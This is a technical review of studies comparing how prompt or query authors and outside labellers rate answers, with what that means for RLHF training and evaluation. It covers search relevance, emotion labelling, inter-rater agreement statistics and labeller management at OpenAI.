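### Bing's searchers as the yardstick

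Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft took the opposite approach and treated searchers' own labels as correct. They collected labels from employees and contractors during their normal searches on Bing, and from members of the public who gave feedback. People labelled the results at or near the moment they needed them. The researchers obtained about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher had rated one higher than the other. They could then check whether other raters ordered each pair the same way.

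Microsoft's best crowd workers were 19% more accurate than its ordinary crowd workers at judging what searchers preferred, its employees 24% and OpenAI's GPT-4 28%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the differences between the human groups are still informative. Neither the best crowd workers nor the employees had typed the queries, but the best crowd workers had more training and closer supervision than the ordinary ones, and the employees were mainly scientists and engineers who worked on measuring search quality.

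Microsoft did not publish the underlying accuracy, so we don't know how often GPT-4 still disagreed with searchers. An improvement of 28% would bring GPT-4 to 77% agreement if ordinary crowd workers had agreed with searchers on 60% of pairs, and to 96% if they had agreed on 75%. The researchers also helped GPT-4 by choosing the version of its instructions that best matched searchers' labels. The test data described what each searcher needed, and Thomas and colleagues expect less accurate labels for ordinary queries that lack such descriptions. A labeller reading a stranger's prompt usually has no such description.

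The team also retrained part of Bing's ranking system on GPT-4's labels while keeping everything else the same. They report that this improved relevance as much as about six months of ordinary work. Outsiders cannot check the figure, but it suggests that labels closer to searchers' preferences can improve a search system as well as the measurement of its quality.

### Authors who change their minds

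If authors' verdicts are the standard, their reliability matters. Sakai and colleagues were unusually well placed to test it, because the seven researchers wrote the 50 search topics themselves, based on things they wanted to know. They judged whether web pages were highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to these topics. For each of the 10,333 topic-page pairs, they also obtained verdicts from a student at Waseda University in Japan and a professional labeller employed by a Chinese company.

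The authors accepted 31% of the pages as relevant or highly relevant, the professionals 36% and the students 46%. To test whether the outsiders had been too generous, perhaps because they did not know exactly what the authors wanted, the authors re-examined 218 pages that they had rejected but both outsiders had accepted, at least one of them as highly relevant. The authors changed their minds about 102 of these pages (47%).

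The share of rejections that authors reversed varied greatly between topics. On whether dark chocolate is good for health, the author reversed 18 of 23, while the author for cases of cultural appropriation reversed only one of ten. When authors upgraded a page to highly relevant, they often noted that they had no idea why they had missed it.

The 218 pages were the most doubtful cases, so the 102 reversals do not mean that authors are wrong about half the time. The reversals amount to only about 3% of all the pages the authors had rejected for the topics they rechecked. The authors also knew that both outsiders had accepted these pages, which may have swayed them. Still, the reversals show that some apparent misunderstandings by outsiders are slips by the author, so a researcher who counts every disagreement as the outsider's error will overestimate the intent gap.

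The two groups of outsiders also differed greatly from each other. On one standard measure, the ranking of search systems from the professionals' judgements correlated at 0.74 with the ranking from the authors' judgements, while the ranking from the students' judgements correlated at only 0.49. The professionals spent an average of 41 seconds per page, the authors 26 and the students 21. The researchers conclude that the motivation and training of outside judges may matter more than whether the judge is the author.

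That conclusion may depend on how clearly the authors had described their topics. The outsiders saw a description with each topic, such as "You want to know the price of a PlayStation 5", which leaves little to guess. Other evidence on whether such descriptions help is mixed. Kinney and colleagues, whose work Sakai and colleagues review, found that statements of intent written by experts improved non-experts' labels. But when Thomas and colleagues gave GPT-4 the topic author's notes on which documents should count as relevant, its agreement with the author rose by an average of only 0.06 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They suggest that GPT-4 may already have had enough information about these public topics to infer what the query meant.

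### Guessing what a writer felt

In *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked writers about themselves instead of about search results. They worked with a free chatbot that recommends products. While people were using it, a language model generated short questions about their feelings and motives, each with four possible answers. For example, a user who asked how to make a blanket might be asked whether they wanted to make one to relax, to give as a gift, to use themselves or just out of curiosity.

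The researchers took 1,962 of these questions, which 327 users had answered, and asked outsiders to guess each user's choice. Three crowd workers and three language models answered every question. Three people from a group of 30 volunteers, whom the researchers had selected and briefed individually, answered a sample of 300. The researchers call the volunteers experts, but they were not experts in the users' problems or lives. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

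| Who guessed | Matched the user's answer | Questions on which all three agreed | Matched when all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 33% | 262 of 1,962 | 37% |
| Selected volunteers | about 42–43% | 46 of 300 | 63% |
| Language models | about 42–43% | 746 of 1,962 | 51% |

The paper gives 42.8% and 42.3% for the language models and the volunteers. Its table and text differ on which figure belongs to which group, but the gap is too small to matter. If raters either knew the answer or guessed at random, the volunteers would have known it about 23% of the time and the crowd workers 11%.

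All three language models gave the same answer to 746 questions, and they were wrong on about half of them. The volunteers agreed with each other less often, but were right more often when they did. This is direct evidence that raters can agree and still be wrong about what a writer had in mind.

Authorship probably doesn't explain all of the gap. The crowd workers finished 30 questions in about nine minutes, too fast to have read all the conversations. The outsiders also saw only the last five messages of a conversation, with long chatbot replies cut short. Some of the options overlapped. For example, a user making a blanket as a gift might also have found it relaxing. Users earned eight cents per answer, which gave them a reason to click through quickly.

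To check that the users' answers were meaningful, Ma and colleagues had language models predict one of a user's answers from five others. The most accurate model was right 47% of the time when given the user's own answers, 44% when given the volunteers' guesses instead, and 41% when given the crowd workers' guesses. The users' labels were therefore slightly more informative than the others. Several of the researchers belong to Echo Group, which runs the chatbot and offers the labelling method as a service, so they have an interest in the result.

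For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who chose the emotions they had expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

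The researchers compared each group's majority view with the author's labels. Their main measure was the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if raters find most of the emotions the author marked and add few that the author did not. The score was 0.32 for people who resembled the author, 0.28 for people who did not, and 0.40 for the language models. A similar background therefore helped a little, but the similar raters still missed most of what the authors reported. One author's post introduced a pet dove and included a smiley face. The author marked the post as love, excitement and optimism, none of which the words state outright.

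About 38% of the emotions the models assigned were correct, the same share as for people who resembled the author. The models did better overall because they found half of the emotions the authors had marked, while those people found 29%. The voting rule may have contributed to this gap. With 28 categories to choose from, people can easily pick different words for a similar feeling, and the majority verdict leaves out any emotion that only one of three people selects.

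The authors' labels were also imperfect. Some authors marked their posts as neutral despite obviously emotional language, and the researchers kept labels that looked doubtful because nobody else could verify what an author had felt.

### From search results and feelings to chatbot answers

None of these experiments had the writer of a prompt and an outsider rate the same chatbot answers, so their figures do not apply directly to RLHF. The Google experiments come closest, because the assessors compared two options side by side, as raters do when they produce preference data, and the owners had once had a real reason to search. The results make it likely that prompt writers would also be somewhat better than outsiders at rating answers to their own prompts, but they do not show how much better.

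Chat differs from search in ways that could move the result in either direction. A prompt often contains more information than a search query, so an outsider has less to guess. But users can skip search results that don't suit them, while a chatbot usually gives one answer with a particular length, tone and level of detail. Annotators of chatbot answers disagree most often about these features, and the prompt may not include the writer's preferences about them. For example, a draft email to a landlord can be relevant and accurate but too blunt for the tenant who has to send it.

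The studies of emotion probably exaggerate the problem. A labeller can recognise clear instructions for making a blanket without knowing why someone wants one. A wrong guess about the motive matters only if it changes which answer the labeller picks. If outsiders misjudged the motive 58% of the time, as the volunteers did, and this reversed their choice in one in five of those cases, about 12% of their ratings would be wrong as a result. The true share could be much lower for factual questions and much higher for personal advice, where a good answer also has to address the writer's feelings.

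Personalisation is likely to widen the gap between authors' and outsiders' ratings. Chouldechova and Mease expected that once search engines adapted results to a user's location and history, outsiders' ratings might become useless for many experiments. The same problem arises when a chatbot draws on earlier conversations. If a tenant told it last week that she hopes to renew her lease, it may write her a gentler email. A labeller who sees only "make this shorter" could mark that email down for being too soft.

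## How to measure the gap in ratings and in trained models

A developer who has only outsiders' ratings can at least check whether the outsiders agree with each other. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who produced none of that data agreed 77.3% of the time, although OpenAI had hired them without a screening test. The researchers also split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the ratings of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers whose ratings they were trained on.

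A drop of under three percentage points suggests that the reward models had learned standards that most labellers shared. But labellers could also have misread strangers' prompts in the same ways, and the reward models could have learned those misreadings too, so the figures don't measure how often any labeller chose the answer the customer wanted.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high just because one verdict is very common. Suppose two labellers each mark 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They both accept 84 and both reject 4, and each accepts 6 that the other rejects. Their raw agreement is 88%. But each of them accepts 90% of the answers, so if they gave out their verdicts at random they would still agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the time. Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for this:

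$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When raters choose between two answers shown in random order, chance agreement is about 50%. On that assumption, κ was roughly 0.45 for one group of InstructGPT labellers and 0.55 for the other.

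Kappa (κ) corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. Suppose two labellers compare 100 pairs of answers, and 20 of the prompts have misleading wording. If both labellers misread what the writer meant in those 20 and pick the wrong answer each time, but agree with the writers on the other 80, their κ is 1 with each other and 0.6 with the writers.

A single rater can also be consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". This annotator will keep giving the same verdicts, so a consistency test won't detect the problem. A developer has to examine how raters understand the question, or compare their ratings with those of the people who wanted the answers.

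### Ratings that change from one day to the next

The writer's own rating is an imperfect measure, because people do not always repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants supplied recent queries from their ChatGPT accounts and compared pairs of answers to them. A model wrote one answer with access to stored facts about the participant and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the choices where they had first thought one answer much better, and 59% of those where they had thought it slightly better.

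A simple model turns this repeat rate into an estimate of how reliable each rating is. Assume that a person has a stable preference between two answers and that each rating reports it with probability q. Two ratings match if both report the preference or both miss it:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.68 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.68)-1}}{2} = 0.8$$

Now take an outsider who correctly identifies the person's stable preference with probability a. The outsider agrees with a single rating if both are right about the preference or both are wrong. If this happens 65% of the time, then

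$$0.8a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.65 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{0.65-0.2}{0.6} = 0.75$$

The outsider appears to be wrong 35% of the time but is wrong about the person's preference only 25% of the time. A researcher who ignored the person's own inconsistency would overestimate the intent gap.

The calculation assumes that all ratings are equally reliable, although strong preferences were clearly more stable than weak ones. It also assumes that a person's slips on the two occasions are independent, but people who remember their earlier choice will repeat it more often and look more reliable than they are. A third assumption is that the outsider's mistakes are unrelated to the person's slips. If both wrongly prefer an answer because it is longer, the formula will overstate the outsider's accuracy. Finally, the calculation treats every failure to repeat a choice as a reversal, but participants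 could answer "about the same", so some of the 24 failures may have been ties.

The sample is also small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which would put the outsider's corrected score from 89% down to 70%.

An outsider in this model could score as high as 80%, above the 68% for the person's own repeat judgements. An outsider who always knew the stable preference would disagree only when the person slipped, whereas a slip on either occasion can spoil a repeat. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed the same effect by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They created two annotators who followed an identical rule with a lot of random noise, which is equivalent to one person judging everything twice. A model trained on their labels agreed with them at a κ of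 0.35, while they agreed with each other at only 0.16. However, when the annotators relied heavily on a variable withheld from the model, much as an outsider may lack the writer's context, the model could agree with them less than they agreed with each other.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* presents a reward model that predicted 72.8% of participants' strong preferences, and describes this as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated such preferences. Under the two-option model, the ceiling for these ratings is about 85%, so the reward model has more room for improvement than that comparison suggests.

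Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used repeated questions in a similar way for tasks such as spotting toxic comments. They define a person's "primary label" as the one the person would give most often if they judged the same item many times. Classifiers for toxic comments had scored up to 0.95 against majority verdicts, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. They calculated that even a classifier that always reproduced the majority verdict would score only 0.73 against individual people's primary labels. For a chatbot's answer, the primary label that matters most for intent is the prompt writer's.

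Repeat ratings also reveal whether a split vote reflects lasting differences between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, count a vote for one answer as +1 and a vote for the other as −1. They let τ stand for how much people's average votes vary from person to person, measured as a variance. Then

$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

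where each D is the probability that two ratings disagree. If half of the raters prefer each answer and report their preference 80% of the time, different people disagree 50% of the time and the same person 32% of the time, so τ is 0.36. If everyone is guessing, both figures are 50% and τ is 0. The votes split evenly in both cases, so a developer with one anonymous vote per person could not distinguish them. A forced choice also hides people who have no preference, whom an option to abstain would reveal. Saravanan and colleagues tested their formulas only on synthetic data.

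Similar algebra applies to the intent gap. Let w be the writer's average vote on a pair of answers and o an outsider's. If both rate the pair twice, then

$$D_{wo} - \frac{D_{ww}+D_{oo}}{2} = \frac{(w-o)^2}{4}$$

The left side is how much more the writer and the outsider disagree with each other than with themselves. If they prefer opposite answers and each reports their own preference 80% of the time, the excess is 36 percentage points. If they prefer the same answer and report it equally reliably, the excess is zero. Carelessness alone adds comparatively little. If they prefer the same answer but the outsider reports it only 60% of the time, while the writer still reports it 80% of the time, the excess is 4 points.

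### Measures on the trained model

An error in the ratings does not always become an error in the model. In the earlier report summaries example, labellers who guessed "plain language" 55% of the time would still have produced the right model, as long as the penalty was weak. So developers need to measure the trained model as well as the ratings.

Measuring the gap can start with a test of the reward model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, on 291 pairs of answers for which participants had a strong preference. It predicted 58.8% of their choices from the query and answers alone, and 52.9% when it also received the stored facts about them. Always picking the answer written without those facts would have been right 55% of the time. When the reward model had the stored facts, it favoured the answer written with them in 81% of pairs, while participants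 preferred that answer in only 45%. A language model trained on such scores would probably learn to bring up personal details more often than people want. The pairs were deliberately chosen because the stored facts made a large difference, so the reward model may do better on ordinary queries. Still, this test compares a reward model with people judging answers to their own queries, which InstructGPT's tests did not do.

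The usual measure of a finished language model is its win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its answer to another model's. To learn about intent, the developer has to ask the people who set the tasks, but inconsistent ratings still push the win rate towards 50%. If a new model suits 80% of the people who set the tasks better, but their ratings match their preferences only 80% of the time, the win rate will be 68%. Outsiders with the same preferences whose ratings matched them 90% of the time would produce a win rate of 74%. That six-point difference would come entirely from how consistently each group rates, so a fair comparison requires repeat ratings from both groups.

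Developers can also look at what people do with an answer. They could check whether the tenant got her boiler repaired, how much of the draft email she rewrote, or whether she gave up halfway. These signals, called implicit feedback, are often ambiguous. She may leave the chat because the email was good or because it was useless. She may rewrite a sentence because reading the draft changed her mind about what she wanted. A repaired boiler is close to her real goal, but it depends on the landlord as well as the email.

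The signal is clearer when the rater has the authority to accept or refuse the work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared such people's verdicts with automated tests in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The tests came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and the tests check whether the change works. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or a model had written them. METR did tell them that the changes had passed automated tests.

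The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline and divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

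The adjustment may make the models look too good. Dividing by 0.68 allows for good changes that maintainers wrongly reject, but not for bad ones they wrongly approve. If they approved 10% of bad changes, an approval rate of 34% would mean (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%, of the changes were good.

Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The share of acceptable changes barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many changes that would have failed the tests with the earlier model now fell short only on code quality.

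The maintainers did not write the models' instructions, so they are not quite task-definers. They also had to review old problems without their usual automated tools. METR stresses that the models had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise after feedback, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since. The study still shows why a developer who wants to know whether an answer is usable should ask the person who would have to use it.

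### Tests tailored to one user

An average win rate may hide that different models suit different people. Many users therefore run their own informal tests, which they call "vibe-testing". *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical users. Of these, 82% had tested models on their own prompts or tasks, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When they judged answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted their way of working.

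The researchers then tried to automate the practice. They described four imaginary programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite standard coding problems as each might have asked them. Other language models judged the answers from that programmer's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won automatically. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o on 9% of the original problems and 94% of the personalised ones. It won on 8% of the problems when they were reworded neutrally, so a change of wording alone cannot explain the reversal. The effect was much weaker for two Qwen models.

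These results show that the choice of prompts can reverse a ranking, but not that the new ranking matches what any real beginner wants. The researchers invented the users, and language models rewrote the prompts and judged the answers. Six graduate students checked some of the judgements and mostly agreed with the language models on the original problems, but the evidence on the personalised ones was inconclusive.

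A real user can compare two models more reliably by taking prompts from their recent work, hiding which model wrote which answer and judging some pairs twice. But a small personal test can detect only a strong preference. With 50 prompts, one model has to win about 64% of the comparisons before luck is an unlikely explanation.

### An experiment that would isolate the source

To find out how much the choice of rater matters, researchers would have to vary who provides the training ratings and who judges the result. They could collect prompts from people with real tasks and generate several answers to each. These task-definers and a group of outsiders would rate the same answers. The researchers would then train two copies of a language model in the same way, one on each set of ratings. Both trained models and the original model would answer new prompts from other task-definers. Those task-definers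 and outsiders would then compare each trained model's answers with the original's, without knowing which model wrote which answer.

The results might look like these invented win rates:

| Source of the training ratings | Judged by task-definers | Judged by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Task-definers | 65% | 58% |
| Outsiders | 57% | 63% |

In this example, training on outsiders' ratings lowers the model's score among users by 8 percentage points. A developer who asked only outsiders would conclude that the score had risen by 5 points. InstructGPT's main evaluation corresponds to the bottom right cell, where outsiders judge a model trained on outsiders' ratings.

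The pattern across all four cells would help to explain why the ratings differ. If each group prefers the model trained on its own ratings, as in the table, the two groups probably want different things from the answers. If outsiders understand the prompts but rate the answers carelessly, their ratings should produce a worse model, and both groups should prefer the one trained on task-definers' ratings, outsiders perhaps by 61% to 56%.

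Each participant should rate answers to their own prompts and to other people's, as in Google's experiments with query owners. Otherwise a difference in skill could look like a difference in intent. The two sets of training ratings should be the same size, and the researchers should repeat the training several times in case one run happens to go well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 57%, they would need task-definers to make about 580 independent judgements of each model.

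The researchers could also give another group of outsiders a short note from each task-definer explaining what they wanted. If a model trained on this group's ratings suited task-definers as well as the one trained on task-definers' own ratings, missing context would be the likely cause of the gap, and developers could close much of it by collecting such notes. The researchers could also ask task-definers for their considered judgement after they had used the answers.

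## Contracted labellers, and labellers who write their own prompts

The outsiders who rate answers for training are usually contracted labellers. A developer selects them, trains them, checks their ratings and decides whom to keep, and each step brings the ratings closer to the developer's own idea of a good answer. OpenAI tightened its control over labelling after labellers in an early project rewarded something the researchers did not want.

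### A model that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers from Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. To explain the task, the researchers gave Scale about 100 of their own comparisons and a few lines of instructions. The instructions described a good summary as one that was accurate, covered the important points and made sense on its own, and a bad one as including information that wasn't in the text. They did not mention copying.

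After training on about 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But they preferred the output of a trivial program that copied the first three sentences to the model's summaries, by 55% to 45% for Reddit and 60% to 40% for news.

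Copying has the advantage that copied sentences are usually true. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with only 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers mainly checked whether a summary matched the original word for word, because this is quick. Ratings went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so by the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

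Low agreement between researchers and labellers had been a warning sign. Two researchers picked the same summary or text as the best of four about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller did so only about 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. (The paper's text and table give different figures for the labellers, between 38% and 46%.) The final evaluation could not reveal the problem because the judges were labellers from the same workforce. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous".

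### How labellers learn the developer's standard

OpenAI tried again a year later in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers' goal was to produce short summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They could not make enough comparisons themselves, so they hired labellers, whose job was to choose as the researchers would have.

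The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labellers, discussed the cases where they disagreed, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style.

New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, as soon as they had picked a summary, they learned which one the researchers had preferred and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

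In the main part of the work, labellers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they thought it meant. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post might miss. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each person's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labellers where they had differed. Labellers could raise difficult cases in a chat room, during office hours or sometimes on a video call. OpenAI dismissed the weakest performers and paid labellers by the hour, which gave them less reason to rush.

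For InstructGPT, OpenAI exercised some of this control before hiring labellers. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether applicants flagged the same sensitive texts as the researchers, ranked answers in a similar order and wrote good replies to sensitive requests. They also asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

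Testing whether applicants agree with the researchers selects for taste as well as skill. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of answers. One answer is clearly better in 60 of them, and in the other 40 the choice depends on whether the rater prefers short or thorough answers. The researchers prefer thorough ones. Every applicant agrees with them on 54 of the clear pairs. Applicants who also prefer thorough answers agree on 36 of the other 40, for a score of 90%, while those who prefer short answers agree on only 4, for a score of 58%. A pass mark of 75% then excludes everyone who prefers short answers, although they are just as good at recognising a clearly better answer. If most customers want short answers, the test widens the intent gap.

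The developer also decides what labellers should do when two good qualities conflict. In InstructGPT's final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first, but labellers could favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. That rule lets the labeller's own taste affect the rating, since two people writing the same email may want different help.

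What a developer tells labellers about the model can change their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long detour. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, while someone who expects it to make mistakes will prefer the detour. In the paper's experiment, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. The theory is about agents that take a series of actions, so the effect may be smaller when people judge a single piece of text.

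Many developers now buy ratings from data companies, a process that Lambert describes. The two sides agree on detailed instructions, and the ratings then arrive in weekly batches. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches for poor quality, while they are still working out with the company exactly what they want.

### What the closer contact achieved

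In the 2020 project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, a difference within the margin of error. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labellers and researchers agreed 73% of the time across all the training data. Each comparison was between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement, and these figures are not directly comparable with the 40% from the earlier project. When researchers had discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that some of the agreement in a labelling project comes from people settling on a common standard as they talk.

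The resulting model no longer relied on copying. After a fairly small model was trained on the ratings, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

The Reddit users who wrote the posts also wrote the human summaries. In one post, a nervous young man asked for advice about a date at the beach. His own summary said that he was "terrified" and asked what to bring and do. The model's summary added that he was cycling there, that the date was the next day and that he was excited. Labellers were to judge how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read nothing else, and the extra details help by that standard. The man may have cared more about getting a busy reader to stop and reply. Of the people involved in the project, users like him came closest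 to defining the task, but nobody asked them to compare the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues brought labellers' judgments closer to the researchers' but did not measure how much either group disagreed with the people who wrote the posts.

### Who writes the prompts

Reddit supplied texts to summarise, but a developer training a general chatbot also needs people to write requests. Sometimes the people who write them also rate the answers. Lambert describes how, in Anthropic's early work on Claude, a labeller held a conversation with the model and chose between two possible replies. Meta did the same for Llama 2. Other datasets in the table include OpenAssistant, a volunteer project; PRISM, a research dataset of conversations with language models; and Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, now called Arena.

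| Data | Who wrote the prompts | Who rated the answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries (2019, 2020) | Reddit users and journalists, for their own purposes | Contracted labellers |
| InstructGPT's rankings (2022) | Customers (80%) and contracted labellers (20%) | Contracted labellers |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data (2022) | Contracted labellers | The labeller who wrote the prompt |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Contracted labellers | The labeller who wrote the prompt |
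| OpenAssistant (2023) | Volunteers | Volunteers, generally not the author |
| PRISM (2024) | Paid study participants | The participant who wrote the prompt |
| Chatbot Arena (from 2023) | Visitors to the website | The visitor who wrote the prompt |
| HelpSteer2 and MultiPref | Mostly real users | Other people, several per answer |

Having labellers rate answers to their own prompts is practical in longer conversations, because the next message usually follows from the reply the labeller has just chosen. Lambert points out that if someone else did the rating, the labeller could not continue the conversation in real time.

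### Invented tasks and real ones

Labellers who rate answers to their own prompts know what they meant, but they will never have to use the answers. Someone who invents a request for an email to a landlord may not notice that the email promises something a tenant couldn't do. Labellers also have to keep thinking of new tasks, and the tasks that come to mind easily may not be the ones people need help with.

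For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to write three kinds of prompt: arbitrary but varied tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts for uses people had described when applying for access to its models. The last kind starts from a real need, although not the labeller's own.

Labellers wrote 89% of the prompts for InstructGPT's demonstrations, while customers wrote 80% of those for its rankings, so comparing the two sets gives a rough idea of how invented prompts differ from real ones. Contractors marked 0.9% of the demonstration prompts as sensitive, against 6.9% of the ranking prompts. If labellers wrote similar prompts for both sets, nearly all the sensitive ones came from customers. People may be reluctant to write embarrassing or distressing prompts for an employer. Contractors also marked fewer of the demonstration prompts as ambiguous (5.1% against 7.9%), perhaps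 because people who invent a task for others to complete explain it more carefully.

The lengths of the prompts are less informative, because the researchers had lengthened many of the labellers' prompts by adding worked examples, often turning one instruction into several prompts this way. Labellers' prompts averaged 437 tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model processes, while customers' prompts averaged 153. The answers that labellers wrote as demonstrations were longer for customers' prompts, averaging 88 tokens compared with 38 for labellers' prompts, so customers seem to have set tasks that needed longer answers.

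Prompts that labellers invent can still be useful. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of tasks from academic research. Academic tasks, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question, often have answers that a computer can check. Such tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. On customers' prompts, a model trained only on the roughly 13,000 demonstrations won about seven in ten comparisons with the models trained on about a million academic examples. Since labellers had written most of the demonstration prompts, the prompts they invented were apparently a better guide to customers' needs than the academic tasks were. The comparison may favour the demonstrations, though, because the same team of labellers wrote them and judged the results.

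All of this concerns the prompts, and it doesn't show how often someone with an invented task would choose a different answer from someone with a real task.

### When raters contradict themselves

Labellers who write their own prompts can still rate the same answer inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictory ratings in PRISM, whose participants scored answers on a scale up to 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person had given the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart. One participant typed "Hello" and scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

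The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases had no plausible basis for a preference. In another 14, people seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, one participant scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled opinion. These counts cover only the contradictory scores, so they don't mean that most ratings in PRISM have no real preference behind them.

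Scores may also exaggerate the problem for RLHF, which mostly uses comparisons. Someone who gives a friendly greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude one every time. Ziegler and colleagues had tried ratings from 1 to 10 and abandoned them, partly because labellers' scores drifted as the model's answers changed.

Ghafouri and colleagues' other dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful a prompt is, not how good an answer is. The researchers selected seven pairs of similar prompts that 100 people had rated. In three pairs, the prompts made the same request in different words. A person's ratings of the two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. A single researcher decided which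 prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a difference the researcher did not.

PluriHarms is also the source of the finding that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of their ratings}}$$

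where each random set has as many prompts as the theme. A value near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. In simulations with five annotators at a time, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. So "highly inconsistent" here covers about half of the annotators, not a few careless ones, and leaving out either half changes some verdicts.

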